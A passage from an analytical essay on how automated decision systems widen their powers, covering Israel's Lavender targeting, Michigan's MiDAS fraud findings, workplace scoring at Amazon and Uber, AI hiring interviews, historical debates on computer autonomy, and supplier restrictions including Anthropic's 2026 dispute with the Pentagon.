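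The New York Times later interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, including over 25 who had helped choose and vet targets. GMA News' *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza assault*, a Reuters summary, reports that mid-ranking officers received authority to order strikes that put up to 20 civilians at risk. The military also removed a daily limit on how many civilians its strikes could endanger. It often estimated the risk with a crude statistical model, based mainly on phone use, instead of watching the targeted building. From November 2023 it tightened the rules and halved the number of civilians it could endanger in attacks on low-level targets, though the rules stayed much looser than before the war.

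A higher limit on civilian deaths makes mistaken identifications far more harmful. If Lavender had marked the wrong man, the strike had no military gain to weigh against the deaths of his family and neighbours.

### The Israeli military's denials

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects much of this account. It told +972 that its tools only assist officers, and that an analyst must independently confirm that each target is legitimate. In a statement to the Guardian, the IDF said it used no AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist", and described Lavender as "simply a database" for comparing intelligence sources. It also said that staff assess the expected military advantage and civilian harm for each target separately, and denied having any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

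The first of those denials is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University by the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre. According to +972, which obtained a recording, he described a tool that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold", he said. He did not name Lavender, and he stressed that people made the final decisions, as the military still maintains.

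*Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024), an attempt to reconcile the two accounts, describes Lavender's output as "suppositions" about who belongs to Hamas. An analyst can treat a supposition as a reason to investigate or as a conclusion, so the written directives the military cites could be genuine even if officers ignored them in October 2023.

The evidence on civilian limits is stronger than the evidence on Lavender's error rate. The Forward's *IDF loosened rules of engagement after Oct. 7* reports that the New York Times investigation confirmed and expanded on earlier Israeli reporting, and that the military acknowledged changing its rules but insisted it had followed the law. The figures of 37,000 people and 10 per cent come from +972's interviews, and later commentary, such as the Lieber Institute's, repeats them without independent sourcing. The interviewees also disagree about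 timing. One said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, while others said approval to rely on Lavender came about two weeks into the war and the list then grew.

If the sources are right, much of this expansion was deliberate, with commanders redefining human targets, raising the civilian limit and dropping the individual checks. It is not known whether any one person weighed all three changes together. Some of the later growth looks more like scope creep. One officer said that when the number of attacks fell, he added about 1,200 people to a system that tracked targets to their homes, "totally of my own accord". In retrospect he thought it was a serious decision, and he said senior officers did not make such decisions.

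### When the penalty changes but the score does not

A cut-off that is sensible for a mild consequence can be reckless for a severe one. Suppose that catching a fraudulent claim is worth $1,000 to the benefits office, and that a flag leads to a phone call that wastes $50 worth of an honest claimant's time. If q is the chance that a flagged claim is fraudulent, B the gain from catching a fraud and C the cost to an honest person, flagging is worthwhile when

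q > C / (B + C).

For the phone call, that is 50/1,050, or about 5 per cent. The flags the office added by loosening its cut-off are right 25 per cent of the time, so they easily justify a call.

Now suppose the office replaces the call with an automatic demand for $1,000 in repayment and a penalty of four times that amount. A wrong flag then costs an honest person $5,000, so flagging is worthwhile only if q is above 5,000/6,000, or 83 per cent. The strict cut-off's flags are right 86 per cent of the time on average, just above that threshold, but the extra flags from the looser cut-off fall far below it. A manager who makes the penalty heavier should therefore also raise the cut-off, though the software doesn't require her to.

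This calculation leaves out two things that might favour the heavier penalty. The penalty may deter fraud, which would increase B, and a quick, reliable appeal process would reduce C. But that process helps only people who learn about the penalty in time to appeal, which was a problem in Michigan.

### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency opened the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to claimants in October 2013. According to *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, a federal appeals ruling published by FindLaw, when the software flagged a claim, it sent the claimant a questionnaire with a multiple-choice question. If the claimant failed to reply or chose certain answers, the program's logic trees produced a fraud finding. The claimant then had 30 days to protest before the finding became final.

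After a final finding, the agency demanded repayment. Midpage's litigation summary, *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, puts the statutory penalty at four times the amount. The agency could take the money from wages and tax refunds. According to the summary, no person reviewed these findings between October 2013 and August 2015.

The flags could be weak evidence. The agency used "income spreading", dividing the wages an employer reported for a quarter across all its weeks. Suppose a woman earned $7,800 in the first six weeks of a quarter, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other seven. Spread over 13 weeks, her wages came to $600 a week, so she appeared to have worked throughout. This would be a good reason to call her employer, but it was not evidence that she had lied.

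Grant Bauserman's case shows how hard it was to stop a finding. According to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), he collected benefits from September 2013 to March 2014. In December 2014 the agency told him he had concealed information and owed $19,910. He protested in time, but the agency still took his tax refund in June 2015. It then looked at the information he had sent, agreed that he had done nothing wrong, and cancelled the finding in September 2015. It returned his money nearly ten months after first accusing him.

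He at least knew about the accusation. In the federal lawsuit *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (Justia, 2019), the plaintiffs alleged that most claimants learned of the findings only after the time to appeal had passed, and that the agency did not answer their calls.

Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases of fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015, and that 93 per cent of those the state reviewed were wrong. According to Justia's summary, the state's auditor general reviewed 22,000 cases, which would mean about 20,500 false findings, or 13 for every correct one. The Associated Press (2017) specified that the rate applied to determinations made by the computer system, so it may not hold for cases that staff handled.

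### Warnings inside the agency

The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* describes what people inside the agency knew. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who ran its policy group, testified that he had advised against using the logic trees for fraud, and that his advice "went unheeded". The record does not establish which director received it. Sharon Moffett-Massey, who became director in April 2014, said that she knew of no real problem and that the system "did what we thought it was to do". She stopped its automatic fraud findings around August 2015, after staff warned her that it was finding fraud too often.

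Other staff handled the consequences without being able to question the finding. The head of the unit that collected overpayments could not halt collection. If claimants rang her unit to dispute the finding, her staff told them to hang up and call customer service, because the agency did not transfer calls between its freephone numbers. Another unit assembled files for the attorney general when claimants went bankrupt, and had no procedure for checking whether the fraud finding was valid. By this stage several people had handled the case without reviewing the accusation.

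From 2011, the agency wanted the software to decide as many parts of a claim as possible. Bridge Michigan reports that the software's design let it operate without human oversight. The US Department of Labor said the agency had exceeded its authority under federal rules. In September 2015 the department told Moffett-Massey that a fraud finding required a full investigation and a chance to rebut the allegation, and that an automated system could not make it. She replied that her staff had searched the manuals and found no such limit. The department read the rules as allowing a discrepancy to start an investigation but not to settle it, and it formally found a violation that November.

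### What the courts decided about MiDAS

In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled by four votes to three that people could seek damages from the state for violations of their constitutional right to due process. Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022) put the number of workers who could sue at about 40,000. The court held that the allegations would justify damages if proved, but did not decide whether they were true. That autumn, the state agreed to settle the class action for $20 million.

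The federal case went worse for the claimants. In 2019 an appeals court let them continue suing agency officials, but in 2023 it granted immunity to the last two officials, Geskey and Moffett-Massey. By then only four plaintiffs remained in the appeal. The agency had sent each of them notices months or years before it collected any money. The court said that no earlier case clearly prohibited this, and it did not decide whether the forms were constitutional.

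The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency kept MiDAS for other work after the automatic fraud findings ended. More than eight years later, in December 2023, the agency's *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues either resolved or addressed* (2023) still listed replacing its "antiquated" computer system as a future task.

### Productivity scores and dismissal at Amazon

Employers can attach heavier consequences to a measurement too. Amazon tracks how quickly its warehouse workers handle items and how long they spend away from their tasks. In a labour dispute over a dismissal in Baltimore, a lawyer for the company wrote that its system generated productivity warnings and terminations without input from supervisors. The Verge, which obtained the letter in 2019, reported that Amazon had dismissed about 300 full-time workers for low productivity in just over a year at a Baltimore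 warehouse with about 2,500 full-time staff.

Amazon denied that an automatic system dismissed anyone, saying that supervisors could override the process and that workers received coaching first. This denial is compatible with the lawyer's letter if the system issues a termination and a supervisor has to step in to prevent it. A worker would then be dismissed if the supervisor did nothing, just as the 950 applicants were rejected when the recruiter left their applications unread.

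A measurement that is accurate enough for planning can still be too inaccurate to justify dismissing someone. Suppose faulty scanners and awkward items push each worker's measured speed up or down by about 10 per cent in a given week. Across 100 workers, unrelated errors mostly cancel out, so the average is wrong by only about 1 per cent, which is fine for deciding how many people to put on a shift. But a worker close to the minimum speed could lose her job because of the 10 per cent error in her own measurement.

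Drivers for Amazon Flex, who deliver parcels as contractors, told Bloomberg in 2021 that software rated their work and that automated emails ended their contracts. Some blamed their low ratings on delays outside their control, such as locked apartment buildings. Amazon called these accounts anecdotal and said they did not represent most drivers' experience. Neither the drivers' accounts nor the Baltimore letter shows what Amazon first intended its tracking to do, so both are better evidence of a severe consequence than of scope creep.

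### Account deactivations at Uber

Uber's software looks for signs that drivers are cheating, for instance by manipulating the app to collect extra fees. Several drivers whose accounts Uber had closed over suspected fraud took the company to court in Amsterdam, arguing that software had in effect dismissed them. Uber replied that a specialist team in Kraków investigated the cases the software flagged, and that two employees had to agree before the company closed an account permanently.

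A district court accepted this explanation in March 2021, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected it in April 2023. The appeal court found that Uber had not shown what its employees contributed to the decisions or what qualified them to judge such cases. Uber also had not spoken to the drivers before closing their accounts. The human role therefore looked largely symbolic, and the court ordered Uber to explain the decisions to the drivers. In companion rulings, it required Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company, to tell drivers more about other automated decisions that affected their work and pay.

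Uber said that people had made the decisions, and pointed out that the ruling concerned only a few drivers, whose accounts it had closed between 2018 and 2020. Those cases can't show how the company treats drivers generally. But the drivers did not have to prove that nobody had looked at their files. European restrictions on automated dismissal gave them grounds to ask what the reviewers had done. Uber held the records, and it could not convince the court that two employees' agreement amounted to a real investigation.

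## Why powers widen, and whether they usually do

Patriot and Maven both ended up doing far more than their first users let them do, and it is tempting to see a general tendency behind such cases. The argument for one has five premises:

- Extending a working system costs little.
- The operator gains from an extension while other people bear the errors.
- Managers judge each change against the last one and not against the original grant.
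- The staff and skills needed to go back disappear.
- Rivals or enemies press for speed.

Low costs, one-sided gains and competition would create pressure to widen a system's powers. Step-by-step approval would weaken the checks on widening, and lost skills would make it hard to reverse. If all this is true, powers should widen more often than they shrink, even if nobody plans it.

### The cost of one more use

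An organisation pays much of the cost of a decision system before the first decision. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, estimate what a recruitment firm would spend on an AI voice agent that interviews job applicants. They assume a single payment of $10,000 to the vendor, followed by $1.30 to $3.03 per interview. An interview by a human recruiter costs $2.48 where wages are low and $6.37 where they are high. (These are adjusted estimates and not the firm's accounts.)

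With low wages and the cheapest AI, the firm saves $1.18 on each interview and needs 8,475 interviews to recover the $10,000. It would not buy the system for a single vacancy with 500 applicants, where it would save only $590. But if it already owns the system and can use it for that vacancy without paying the vendor again, it gains the full $590.

Extending a system sometimes takes more money or work than this. When wages are low and the AI is the most expensive option, each automated interview costs 55 cents more than a human one, so the system doesn't pay for itself at any volume. Maven's detectors needed new images and retraining before they worked in new surroundings. Automating one task can also create work for other people, which offsets some of the saving. Among people the firm eventually hired, recruiters took a median of 6.7 days to decide on an offer after an AI interview, compared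 with 2.6 days after an interview they had conducted themselves.

But these costs restrain only an operator who has to pay them. An employer that reuses a score without testing it saves the cost of the test, and the applicants suffer from the errors.

### Who pays for mistakes

The WISeR pilot in Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people, creates an unusually direct version of this incentive. It requires prior authorization for 16 services in six states and involves about 6.4 million patients. In each state, a private vendor uses AI to flag treatments of doubtful value and keeps a share of what Medicare saves through refusals. Think Global Health reports that a health-technology consultant suggested the share could be 20 per cent. At that rate, the vendor would earn $1,000 for refusing a $5,000 procedure and nothing for approving it. If the refusal is wrong, the patient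 goes without treatment they need.

It is harder to tell whether the incentive has changed any decisions. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, is suing the agency that runs Medicare for records of the algorithms. It claims that the pilot approves only 62 per cent of requests in Texas at first and 84 per cent after human review, compared with more than 92 per cent in Medicare Advantage. If those figures are right, human reviewers reversed 22 of every 38 initial refusals, so the first screening was too strict, but the review was more than a formality. The agency denies any wrongdoing. An engineer at one of the vendors said anonymously that government employees make the final decisions. The vendor in Oklahoma says it approves 88 per cent of requests immediately and has a doctor and a nurse review the rest.

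Operators also suffer from some of their mistakes. An employer that rejects good applicants ends up with worse staff, and an insurer that refuses too much may lose customers or face lawsuits. Nearly 70 per cent of Americans consider prior authorization a burden, and UnitedHealthcare and other commercial insurers have recently cut back their use of it. The premise is therefore strongest where the people harmed aren't customers who can leave, as with benefit claimants and civilians in a war, or where they never learn of the mistake, as with most rejected applicants.

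### Small steps and total limits

Suppose an insurer's software denies 2 per cent of valid claims when the board approves it. The board lets staff adjust the software as long as no single change adds more than 2 percentage points to that rate. Over the next three years, staff make five changes, each adding 1 point. The table compares the board's rule with a limit of 3 points on the total increase.

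| Change | Wrongful denials if it goes ahead | Added since the board's approval | Limit of 2 points per change | Limit of 3 points in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3% | 1 point | Allowed | Allowed |
| Second | 4% | 2 points | Allowed | Allowed |
| Third | 5% | 3 points | Allowed | Allowed |
| Fourth | 6% | 4 points | Allowed | Stopped |
| Fifth | 7% | 5 points | Allowed | Stopped |

If the insurer receives 100,000 valid claims a year, wrongful denials rise from 2,000 to 7,000 under the board's rule, although every change used only half its allowance. The total limit would have capped them at 5,000. The board's rule limits each change but not their total, so 20 changes of 2 points each would bring the rate to 42 per cent without breaking the rule.

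Small steps are also harder to detect. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the first change at the usual 5 per cent significance level, an auditor would have to check about 3,800 valid claims from before the change and as many from after it. Detecting the fifth change, from 6 to 7 per cent, would take about 9,500 of each. Comparing the final version with the original would take only about 270 of each, because the difference is five times as large.

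The arithmetic shows how a total can go unnoticed, but the evidence that organisations work this way comes mainly from case histories, such as NASA's gradual acceptance of O-ring damage.

A total limit can block worthwhile changes. The fourth change might raise the rate of wrongful denials by 1 percentage point but halve the time patients wait for an answer. The original rate may also be a poor standard. If human claims handlers had wrongly denied 8 per cent of valid claims before the insurer bought the software, even the fifth version would be an improvement. The board can deal with both problems by using the limit to trigger a review. When a change would breach the limit, the board looks at everything that has changed since its first approval and decides whether to set a new one.

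### Losing the means to go back

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 1976 that introducing computers into a complex activity "may constitute an irreversible commitment", because an organisation can build so much around a computer that removing it would wreck the organisation (quoted in Rough Type's *Eliza’s world*). He admits that this is "virtually a tautology". The argument describes organisations that already depend on their computers, and doesn't show how many reach that point.

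*From decision aiding to the massive use of algorithms* (Bellenguez, Brauner and Tsoukiàs, 2024) explains how the dependence might develop. Designers have to fix the inputs and the method of searching for solutions in advance, since reopening those choices for every decision would waste the time that automation saves. Experienced staff then get out of practice at analysing cases themselves, and new staff never learn how. Both groups see the problem only through the software, so they are unlikely to notice when its model needs changing.

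Bellenguez and colleagues' running example is a manager who plans delivery routes. Someone who plans by hand rarely finds the shortest route, and the slack lets drivers adapt their work a little. Software that minimises distance can remove the slack. A manager who has only ever used the software may not know that the slack existed or that drivers relied on it to rest. Bellenguez and colleagues call this loss of judgement "ethical deskilling". They give no measurements, only an argument, so the Army's report that its Patriot control officers had lost some of their skill at tracking aircraft is better evidence that such losses occur.

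Operators can still withdraw a power without removing the software. Michigan stopped MiDAS from making automatic fraud findings but kept it for other work. Withdrawing one power requires far fewer spare staff and skills than replacing the system, so this premise is weaker for a single power than for the whole system.

### Pressure for speed

In air defence, decisions have to be fast because a missile is approaching. The time pressure is milder in recruitment, but Jabarian and Henkel report that the firm they studied tries to reach applicants before competing companies do. Its AI agent, which was available at all hours, cut the median wait for an interview from about 12 hours to under 8.

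AI interviews did not make the whole hiring process faster. The median time from application to first day at work was 22 days with AI interviews and 19 with human ones, although the difference was only marginally significant. Recruiters spent the time saved on interviews on their reviews. A firm in a hurry would naturally try to shorten those reviews next, and they are where people still decide whom to hire.

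Competition makes organisations more likely to widen a system's powers, but a sufficiently visible mistake can outweigh that pressure. After Patriot systems shot down friendly aircraft, the Air Force made their crews wait for permission to fire. A military can accept a slower response when it fears its weapons will hit its own side.

### The dispute over Wiener's warning

Computer scientists were arguing about speed and control long before employers had ranking software. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, described his fears in a lecture in December 1959. *Science* published a version the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. Wiener (1960) argues that people may understand a machine's strategy only after it has finished its task, so although they are free to criticise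 the strategy, their criticism comes too late.

Wiener's example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. Unsold bottles may bankrupt the owner before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener concludes that anyone who starts a machine too fast to interrupt must be sure that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they really want.

Wiener also pointed to a checkers program that could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of learning. Arthur Samuel, who had written such a program, replied in *Science* that September. He wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and that any intentions it seems to have are its programmer's or follow from rules the programmer laid down (extract reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*).

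Samuel was right that a program has no will of its own, but Wiener's bottle factory makes too many bottles without one, by doing exactly what the owner asked. Samuel's reply also assumes one programmer with one set of intentions. In a modern insurer, a vendor writes the software, an executive chooses the cut-off and a manager decides how many people review the results. All three may get what they intended and still produce a combined result that none of them intended.

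Commenting on one of Wiener's earlier papers, Samuel (1981) was no less critical than before. He called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified" and accused Wiener's followers of "flaying the computer for man's failings". A critic of scope creep could fully accept the second point, since it is people who grant the powers and fail to check how far they have grown.

Weizenbaum worried about whether anyone could dispute a computer's answer. *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (Weizenbaum, 1972) contrasts programs built on an explicit theory with the "enormous patchworks" used by governments and armies, including systems that selected targets in Vietnam. Someone who doubts an answer from a mathematics program can examine the mathematics, but a patchwork has no theory to examine. By 1976 he wanted some decisions kept from computers altogether. In a passage quoted in *The Limits of Computation*,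 he wrote that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements but "ought not be given such tasks". He thought even their correct answers would rest on grounds no human being should accept.

The philosopher James Moor thought this settled in advance a question that people ought to test. *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (Moor, 1979) proposes judging a computer by its record where right answers are clear, as in betting on horses, and by the reasons it can give where they are not. Moor cites MYCIN, a program that recommended drugs for bacterial infections and could explain its choices. In an early evaluation, experts found 75 per cent of its recommendations acceptable.

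Moor argued that people should not always be able to overrule a computer. If computers drove more safely than people, for example, and accidents soared whenever someone took over, it would be better to prevent people from doing so. The only decisions he would never delegate are those about our basic goals and values. But he said that people have a continuing duty to ask how competent a computer is and why it should decide instead of a person. He warned that economic incentives could discourage them from asking.

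Moor has the better argument about competence, because Weizenbaum asserts, without showing why, that a computer's grounds must always be unacceptable. But a ban has a practical advantage. Under Moor's approach, an operator can justify each extension by the success of the last one, which is how the insurer reached 7 per cent. A ban on software that sentences criminals can't be relaxed one percentage point at a time, although an official could still evade it by calling the software decision support.

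### AI interviews that improved hiring

Giving software a larger role improved the results in Jabarian and Henkel's experiment, a good modern example of the evidence Moor demanded. They worked with PSG Global Solutions, which recruits people in the Philippines for entry-level customer-service jobs. Applicants spoke to a human recruiter or an AI voice agent that disclosed it was an AI, or were allowed to choose between the two. According to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), 67,056 of the 70,884 applications were eligible for random assignment, and 53,660 of those went directly to a human or an AI interviewer.

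Human recruiters scored every interview and considered it alongside a standardised test when making each hiring decision. They offered jobs to 9.73 per cent of the applicants assigned to the AI and 8.70 per cent of those assigned to a person. Applicants in the AI group were 18 per cent more likely to start a job and 17 per cent more likely to stay in it for at least a month.

The extra offers do not seem to have come from recruiters becoming less demanding, since the people they hired should then have done worse. Among applicants who accepted an offer, those interviewed by the AI were 6 per cent more likely to be employed a month later. Jabarian and Henkel (2026), in a newer version of the paper, add that the productivity of the hired workers did not decline. The firm's recruiters had expected the AI to do worse. Jabarian and Henkel think it helped because it ran interviews more consistently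 and drew out more job-relevant information.

Applicants also seemed content with the AI interviews. When they had a choice, 78 per cent picked the AI. After AI interviews, 3.3 per cent of applicants reported gender discrimination, compared with 6.0 per cent after human ones. However, 5 per cent of applicants ended the interview because they did not want to talk to an AI, and technical problems affected 7 per cent of interviews. A month is also a short time to judge a hire. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the firm after the study ended, though the random assignment and the plan registered in advance left less room for bias.

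The software's role was widened deliberately, and the firm could compare the results with its old method. The recruiters also appear to have kept real authority. For applicants interviewed by the AI, they gave less weight to the interview and more to the language test, which suggests that they weighed the new information rather than just accepting it. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* raises the possibility that machine screening "could evolve into AI selection". That would remove the human judgement present in every arm of the experiment, so these results can't justify it.

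### How common widening is

A successful extension like this rarely leads to a lawsuit, and most known cases come from lawsuits and scandals. Creep can therefore look much more common among known cases than it is among all systems. Suppose that 1,000 systems are in use and 100 of them have crept. If investigators find 30 per cent of the systems that crept and 1 per cent of the rest, they will have 30 cases with creep and nine without. Creep would then appear in 77 per cent of known cases, although it had happened in only 10 per cent of systems.

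The same 77 per cent could also arise if creep were much more common. If investigators were only three times as likely to find a system that had crept as one that hadn't, just over half of all systems would have crept. Nobody knows which ratio is closer to the truth. Some creep must also escape investigation, since nominal review leaves tidy records and armies classify their records.

Systems that shrink or disappear are easy to miss too. Amazon abandoned a recruiting tool, special operators in Somalia disconnected an early version of Maven's software, and Los Angeles County's homelessness program did not shift towards control. People rarely sue over a program that its owner has switched off. Systems that survive have more time to acquire new powers, so a study of old systems still in use would overstate how often systems grow.

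No census of deployed systems exists to correct for this. Think Global Health cites a finding by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners that more than 80 per cent of US health insurers used some form of AI in 2024. That figure is a share of companies and doesn't show what each system was first allowed to do or what it does now. The five premises explain how powers can widen but not how often they do, so the claim that powers usually widen remains unproven.

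### Data that could settle the question

A fair test would begin with systems on the day they enter service, before anyone knows how they will turn out. Regulators could require operators to register each system's original scope on all five bounds. Researchers independent of the operators could then pick about 400 systems at random and follow them for, say, five years. This sample would estimate, to within about 5 percentage points, the share of systems whose scope had widened.

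The researchers would have to record reductions and retirements as carefully as extensions. They would also need to know whether anyone had approved the whole change and whether error rates had risen or fallen. Otherwise they would count a carefully tested AI interviewer the same way as a batch of refusals that nobody had read.

Separate experiments could test the causes. Medicare could pay some of its vendors a fixed fee and others a share of the savings, then compare how often reviewers overturn each group's refusals. An insurer with many review committees could show a randomly chosen half of them the original limits alongside every proposed change. If those committees approved as many extensions as the others, the premise about small steps would look much weaker.

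## Limits set by designers and suppliers

The people who build or sell a system can try to stop its powers from growing by declining to build it, removing a feature, forbidding some uses in the contract, or ending supply. How much this achieves depends on who can reverse their decision and whether the buyer can get the same thing elsewhere.

| Means of restraint | Who can undo it | What a determined buyer can do |
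|---|---|---|
| Not building the system | The designer, by starting again | Build it or buy one from someone else |
| Removing a feature | The vendor, in a later version | Buy the feature from a rival |
| Restricting use by contract | Both parties together, or the buyer alone if the vendor cannot see what it does | Break the terms, or demand new ones at renewal |
| Withdrawing service | The supplier | Move its data and work to another company |

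A contract differs from the other three in that the software can still do what the contract forbids.

### Amazon's recruiting tool

In 2014 Amazon began building a program that rated job applicants from one to five stars. Reuters reported in October 2018 that the company had given up on it because it rated women lower for software and other technical jobs. Engineers had trained it on résumés sent to Amazon over ten years, mostly by men. The program lowered the rating of résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and those from graduates of two women's colleges.

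The engineers made the program ignore those terms, but they could not rule out that it would find others. Suppose, for example, that 500 men and 500 women apply for jobs, and an employer hires 80 of the men and 20 of the women. A certain verb appears on 30 per cent of the men's résumés and 10 per cent of the women's. It has nothing to do with ability, and within each sex, applicants who use it are hired at the same rate as those who don't. Of the 200 people who use the verb, the employer hires 26, or 13 per cent. Of the other 800, it hires 74, or about 9 per cent. A program trained on these decisions would learn to reward the verb. Amazon's program favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on men's résumés.

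Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017, more than a year before the public heard of the project. The company said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates. Reuters's sources said recruiters looked at its recommendations but did not rely on them alone.

Amazon kept a much weaker version for chores such as deleting duplicate profiles, and set up a new team to try again. In November 2022 the news site Recode described an internal Amazon document from 2021 about another program, which compared applicants' résumés with those of successful employees and could send people to an interview without involving a recruiter. According to the document, the new program showed no sign of disadvantaging protected groups. If that is right, Amazon may have replaced a bad system with an acceptable one, but it held off automating this judgement only until its engineers thought they could do it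 better.

### HireVue's facial analysis

HireVue sells software that employers use to interview applicants by video and score their answers. The scores used to depend partly on applicants' facial movements. In November 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, complained to the Federal Trade Commission that this was unfair and deceptive. In January 2021 HireVue announced that it had stopped including facial analysis in new assessments in 2020. It said that its software had become better at analysing language and that, for most jobs, the visual data added little.

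The company's research indicated that the feature added little accuracy, and the complaint brought it to a regulator's attention. Both made the feature easier to give up, so it is hard to say which mattered more.

HireVue still scored what applicants said, and the campaign group objected that its continued analysis of speech and intonation raised similar concerns. Of the five bounds, the inputs had narrowed, but the purpose, the people covered and the consequences had not changed. Applicants no longer had to worry about how their faces moved, which is a real gain for people whose expressions are unusual because of a disability, but they could still lose the job because of an automated score.

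### Google's exit and its weapons pledge

Google's work for Project Maven, the Pentagon program that began by labelling objects in drone video, became public in March 2018. Thousands of employees signed a letter saying that Google should not be in the business of war, and some resigned. In June the company told staff it would not renew the contract. A week later its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published AI principles that included a promise not to design or deploy AI for weapons or other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people.

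Google's pledge ruled out less than the protesters had demanded. It would arguably have allowed the contract that caused the dispute, because software that labels trucks in a video does not have injury as its main purpose. Pichai also said that Google would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

Google needed no outside approval to drop its pledge against certain uses of AI, and it did so in February 2025. In a blog post, senior executives James Manyika and Demis Hassabis cited global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead. In its new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights but does not list forbidden uses. By the end of that year, the Pentagon was offering Google's Gemini models to its staff.

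The main result of Google's exit from Maven was that Palantir replaced it as supplier. The exit may have delayed the project, but it did not narrow the role the military gave the software, and it removed a group of engineers who had been willing to object.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli intelligence unit, was storing a vast collection of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud servers in Europe. Their sources said the recordings had helped officers prepare air strikes in Gaza. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. In a review published that May, the company had found no evidence that the Israeli military had broken its terms or used its products to harm people in Gaza.

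Microsoft opened another review. On September 25 its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had cut off a unit of Israel's defence ministry from some storage and AI services. Microsoft's other work for the Israeli military continued.

Microsoft could enforce its terms because the unit was renting Microsoft's machines. The restriction had been in those terms throughout, but Microsoft does not look at what customers store, so it relied on journalists to tell it where to look and on its business records for the review. According to the Guardian, the unit moved the recordings out of the Dutch data centre within days of the August report and planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. The recordings were apparently gone by the time Microsoft acted. Losing the AI services may have hindered the unit for a while, but the surveillance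 does not seem to have depended on Microsoft.

### Anthropic's two restrictions

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tried to keep two limits in its contracts with the US military, and the dispute went to court. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, under looser terms than those for ordinary customers. They could use it to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. The terms always banned its use for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, in which Claude might identify a target, determine that it met the criteria and launch a weapon by itself.

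Neither ban was built into the software, and Anthropic had only the customer's promise to observe them. After handing the model to the Pentagon or one of its contractors, Anthropic could not see what users asked, alter the model or shut it down. Microsoft, by contrast, had been able to close an account.

The Pentagon accepted these terms for about two years. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

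### The demand for any lawful use

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform for AI tools. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two bans. On January 9, 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

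Such a clause removes the supplier's limit on what the system may be used for and leaves only legal limits. Almost no military use of the system can then exceed the purpose in the contract. The change was hardly scope creep, though, because Hegseth had authority over the contracts and made the decision openly.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the ban on autonomous warfare by saying that Claude could not yet do the job reliably and that a mistake could be grave. He defended the ban on surveillance by arguing that AI makes things possible that existing law "was not written to address". He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

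Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. By Anthropic's undisputed account, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors would never hold "any veto power" over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. Otherwise he would either designate the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies, to compel it to provide Claude without the bans. The second threat is hard to reconcile with the first, which treats Claude as too dangerous to use.

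Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with the company. He said Anthropic would continue serving the Pentagon for up to six months. According to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), the government had never before applied this kind of designation to an American company.

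Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, set out the formal justification in a four-page memo dated March 2. He wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation, and that it had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He also complained that the company was hostile in the press. On March 4, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract and said, "I think we are very close here."

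### The California ruling

The Pentagon had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures that month, and on August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims.

Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which violated the First Amendment, and had denied the company a fair hearing beforehand. She also held that Anthropic did not fit the statute, which covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system. By then the government had backed away from the idea that Anthropic had secret access to deployed models, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other AI model whose workings nobody can inspect. Its only remaining claim was that it could not trust Anthropic.

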